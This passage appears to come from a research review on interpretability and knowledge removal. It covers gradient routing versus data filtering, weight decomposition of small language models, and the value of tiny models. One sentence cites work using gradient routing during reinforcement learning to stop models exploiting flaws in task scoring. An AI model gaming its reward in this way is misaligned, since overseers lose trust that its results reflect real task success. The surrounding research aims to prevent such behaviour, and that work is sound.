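Removing knowledge of stories about deadlines looks weak even when filtering is perfect, because these stories share most of their language with other stories and a model can predict them fairly well without having seen any. Technical subjects depend more on specialised knowledge. In experiments with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the removed knowledge became harder to recover as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gradient routing gave results close to those of filtering at each size. The story experiment therefore identified a method that also worked in larger models, but it understated how much the method could remove.

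Gradient routing also kept its advantage over filtering when labels were missing. With half the data labelled, the 800-million-parameter models had a ratio of 0.60 on removed subjects with gradient routing and 0.85 with filtering. Absorption probably explains this, which would make it a small-model finding that holds in larger models, but Roland and colleagues have not tested the mechanism directly. When all the data had labels, the simpler method of training small add-on modules after the main run worked about as well.

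The results for the largest models are also less certain. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its settings. They have not tested the method at the scale of leading commercial models or studied how later training affects the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes using a related method during the later training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, to stop them from exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored.

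### Splitting a model's weights into parts

Weight decomposition tries to split a model's parameters into simple parts, each with its own function, whereas sparse autoencoders describe the model's activity. The first main decomposition method required too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a more scalable version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and tested it on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

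The 2026 study added a tougher test, which Bushnaq and colleagues first got working on toy models and a model trained on SimpleStories. They then applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each part measures how strongly the direction $v_c$ is present in its input and adds the direction $u_c$ to its output in proportion. A separate network estimates each part's importance for each token as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If the estimates are right, multiplying each part by any number between $g_c$ and 1 should barely change the prediction.

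The requirement covers every combination of such numbers because the effects of removing different parts can cancel out. Suppose one part raises the score of "dog" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly pass them. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, which shows that it matters.

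The decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token. The model's predictions got worse as the tests became more demanding:

| Parts kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
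| Only parts with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A deliberate search for harmful combinations did much more damage. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the altered model gave almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition must withstand every possible search, since unused parts always interfere slightly, but they expected a better result.

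Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one of the parts to make the model complete many emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional method trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge choosing an example that suited their method. The edit is still useful evidence because it confirms a prediction about what that part does.

Researchers have therefore extended weight decomposition from models trained on stories to one trained on broader text, but not to large models. The model trained on the Pile has almost the same depth, width and total size as TinyStories-33M, so decomposing TinyStories-33M in the same way would be a useful comparison. If its decomposition needed far fewer parts per token, or survived longer searches, the narrower training text would be a likely reason, although the two models also differ in some design details.

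### The case for studying tiny models

Defenders of tiny models argue that a science should begin with systems simple enough to understand fully. A researcher can train a tiny model many times, test every part of it and sometimes know in advance what a correct explanation should look like. All of this is harder with a web-scale model, where an explanation can seem convincing because nobody can check the rest of the system.

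The results also support using tiny models to reject bad methods with little compute. Cloud and colleagues found that retraining the 28-million-parameter story models undid most of the effect of a popular method for removing knowledge after training. The same method failed quickly in the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, and Roland and colleagues reversed most of the effect of a similar method at 800 million parameters. Another design, which gives each subject its own feed-forward networks with no shared core, did badly on stories, so Roland and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

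But researchers can also reject a good method because of a small test. The SimpleStories results would have suggested that gradient routing barely works if there had been no comparison with filtering, so a good baseline is as important as the small model.

These methods have mostly not yet produced the complete explanations researchers hoped for. Even in the four-layer model trained on the Pile, predicting a closing bracket after "< u" involved 162 parts, and the model gave that bracket a probability of only 12%. For a slightly longer prompt, an explanation's 14 parts predicted the bracket correctly when all the other parts were absent, but the explanation failed completely in the search for harmful combinations of parts.

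### Would a complete account be a list of heuristics?

Critics doubt that fully explaining a story-trained model would be worth the effort. Simple rules and memorised phrases may be enough to predict most of TinyStories, especially in a one-layer model. A full explanation might then be a long list of shortcuts for children's stories that reveals little about how a large model writes software or proves a theorem. Nguyen found a close match between models' predictions and n-gram rules, which makes this worry plausible, although Nguyen chose the matching rules after seeing the predictions.

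Even a one-layer model can do more than apply a list of separate rules. Suppose that, in a set of stories, the right drink depends on both the character and the time of day:

| Character | Time | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | morning | milk |
| Tom | evening | tea |
| Lily | morning | tea |
| Lily | evening | milk |

Rules that each link one earlier word to a drink cannot solve this, even if the model adds up their scores, because "Tom" goes equally often with milk and tea, and so does "morning". Two attention heads in one layer can solve it, because each head's attention adds up to 1, so attending more to one word means attending less to the others. The first head attends to "Lily" if that name is present and otherwise to the time. It can then favour the right drink in stories about Tom and have no effect in stories about Lily. The second head does the same with the names swapped. An explanation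 must therefore include how the rules block one another, and which words occur together in the stories determines which of these interactions matter.

Large models may also consist mostly of heuristics, in which case learning to describe thousands of them would be good practice. Researchers could also learn whether the list of heuristics has a shorter explanation. The critics' objection is stronger for abilities that tiny models lack. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, so they had to rely on loss. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many of their model's parts deal with closing brackets partly because this is one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well. Studying such a model more closely would not reveal how a larger one plans or reasons.

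### Studying a large model on narrow text

Researchers can instead study a large model on a narrow range of text, such as arithmetic problems or sentences in which John gives Mary a drink. This keeps the problem manageable while letting them directly study the model they care about. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model's weights for only a subset of the data, which might take much less work than explaining the whole model.

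Circuits in a large model overlap, which can make an explanation based on a narrow set of inputs misleading. Suppose a group of neurons seems to handle addition when the model reads only sums. On ordinary text, the same neurons may respond mostly to dates or prices, and other neurons that were inactive during the sums may change how the group works. Calling the group an addition circuit would then misrepresent its main role, even if that explanation predicted the model's answers to sums. If a tiny model is trained only on sums, a researcher can test an explanation on everything the model learned to do. The tiny model may also have enough spare capacity to keep its features separate, although a small model trained on more varied text may have to overlap them too. It is still unknown whether the tiny model's solution resembles the large model's.

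For weight decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to check whether narrow explanations fit together. Suppose that the parts $S_1$ explain the model's prediction on one text, $x_1$, and the parts $S_2$ explain its prediction on another. If $f(x \mid S)$ is the prediction on text $x$ using only the parts $S$, adding the second set should not spoil the first explanation:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

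The condition rules out some explanations that would otherwise look perfect. For example, a researcher could invent a separate set of weights for every training example, each giving the right output on its own example. These weights would pass every narrow test, but they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works, and combining them would generally produce wrong predictions.
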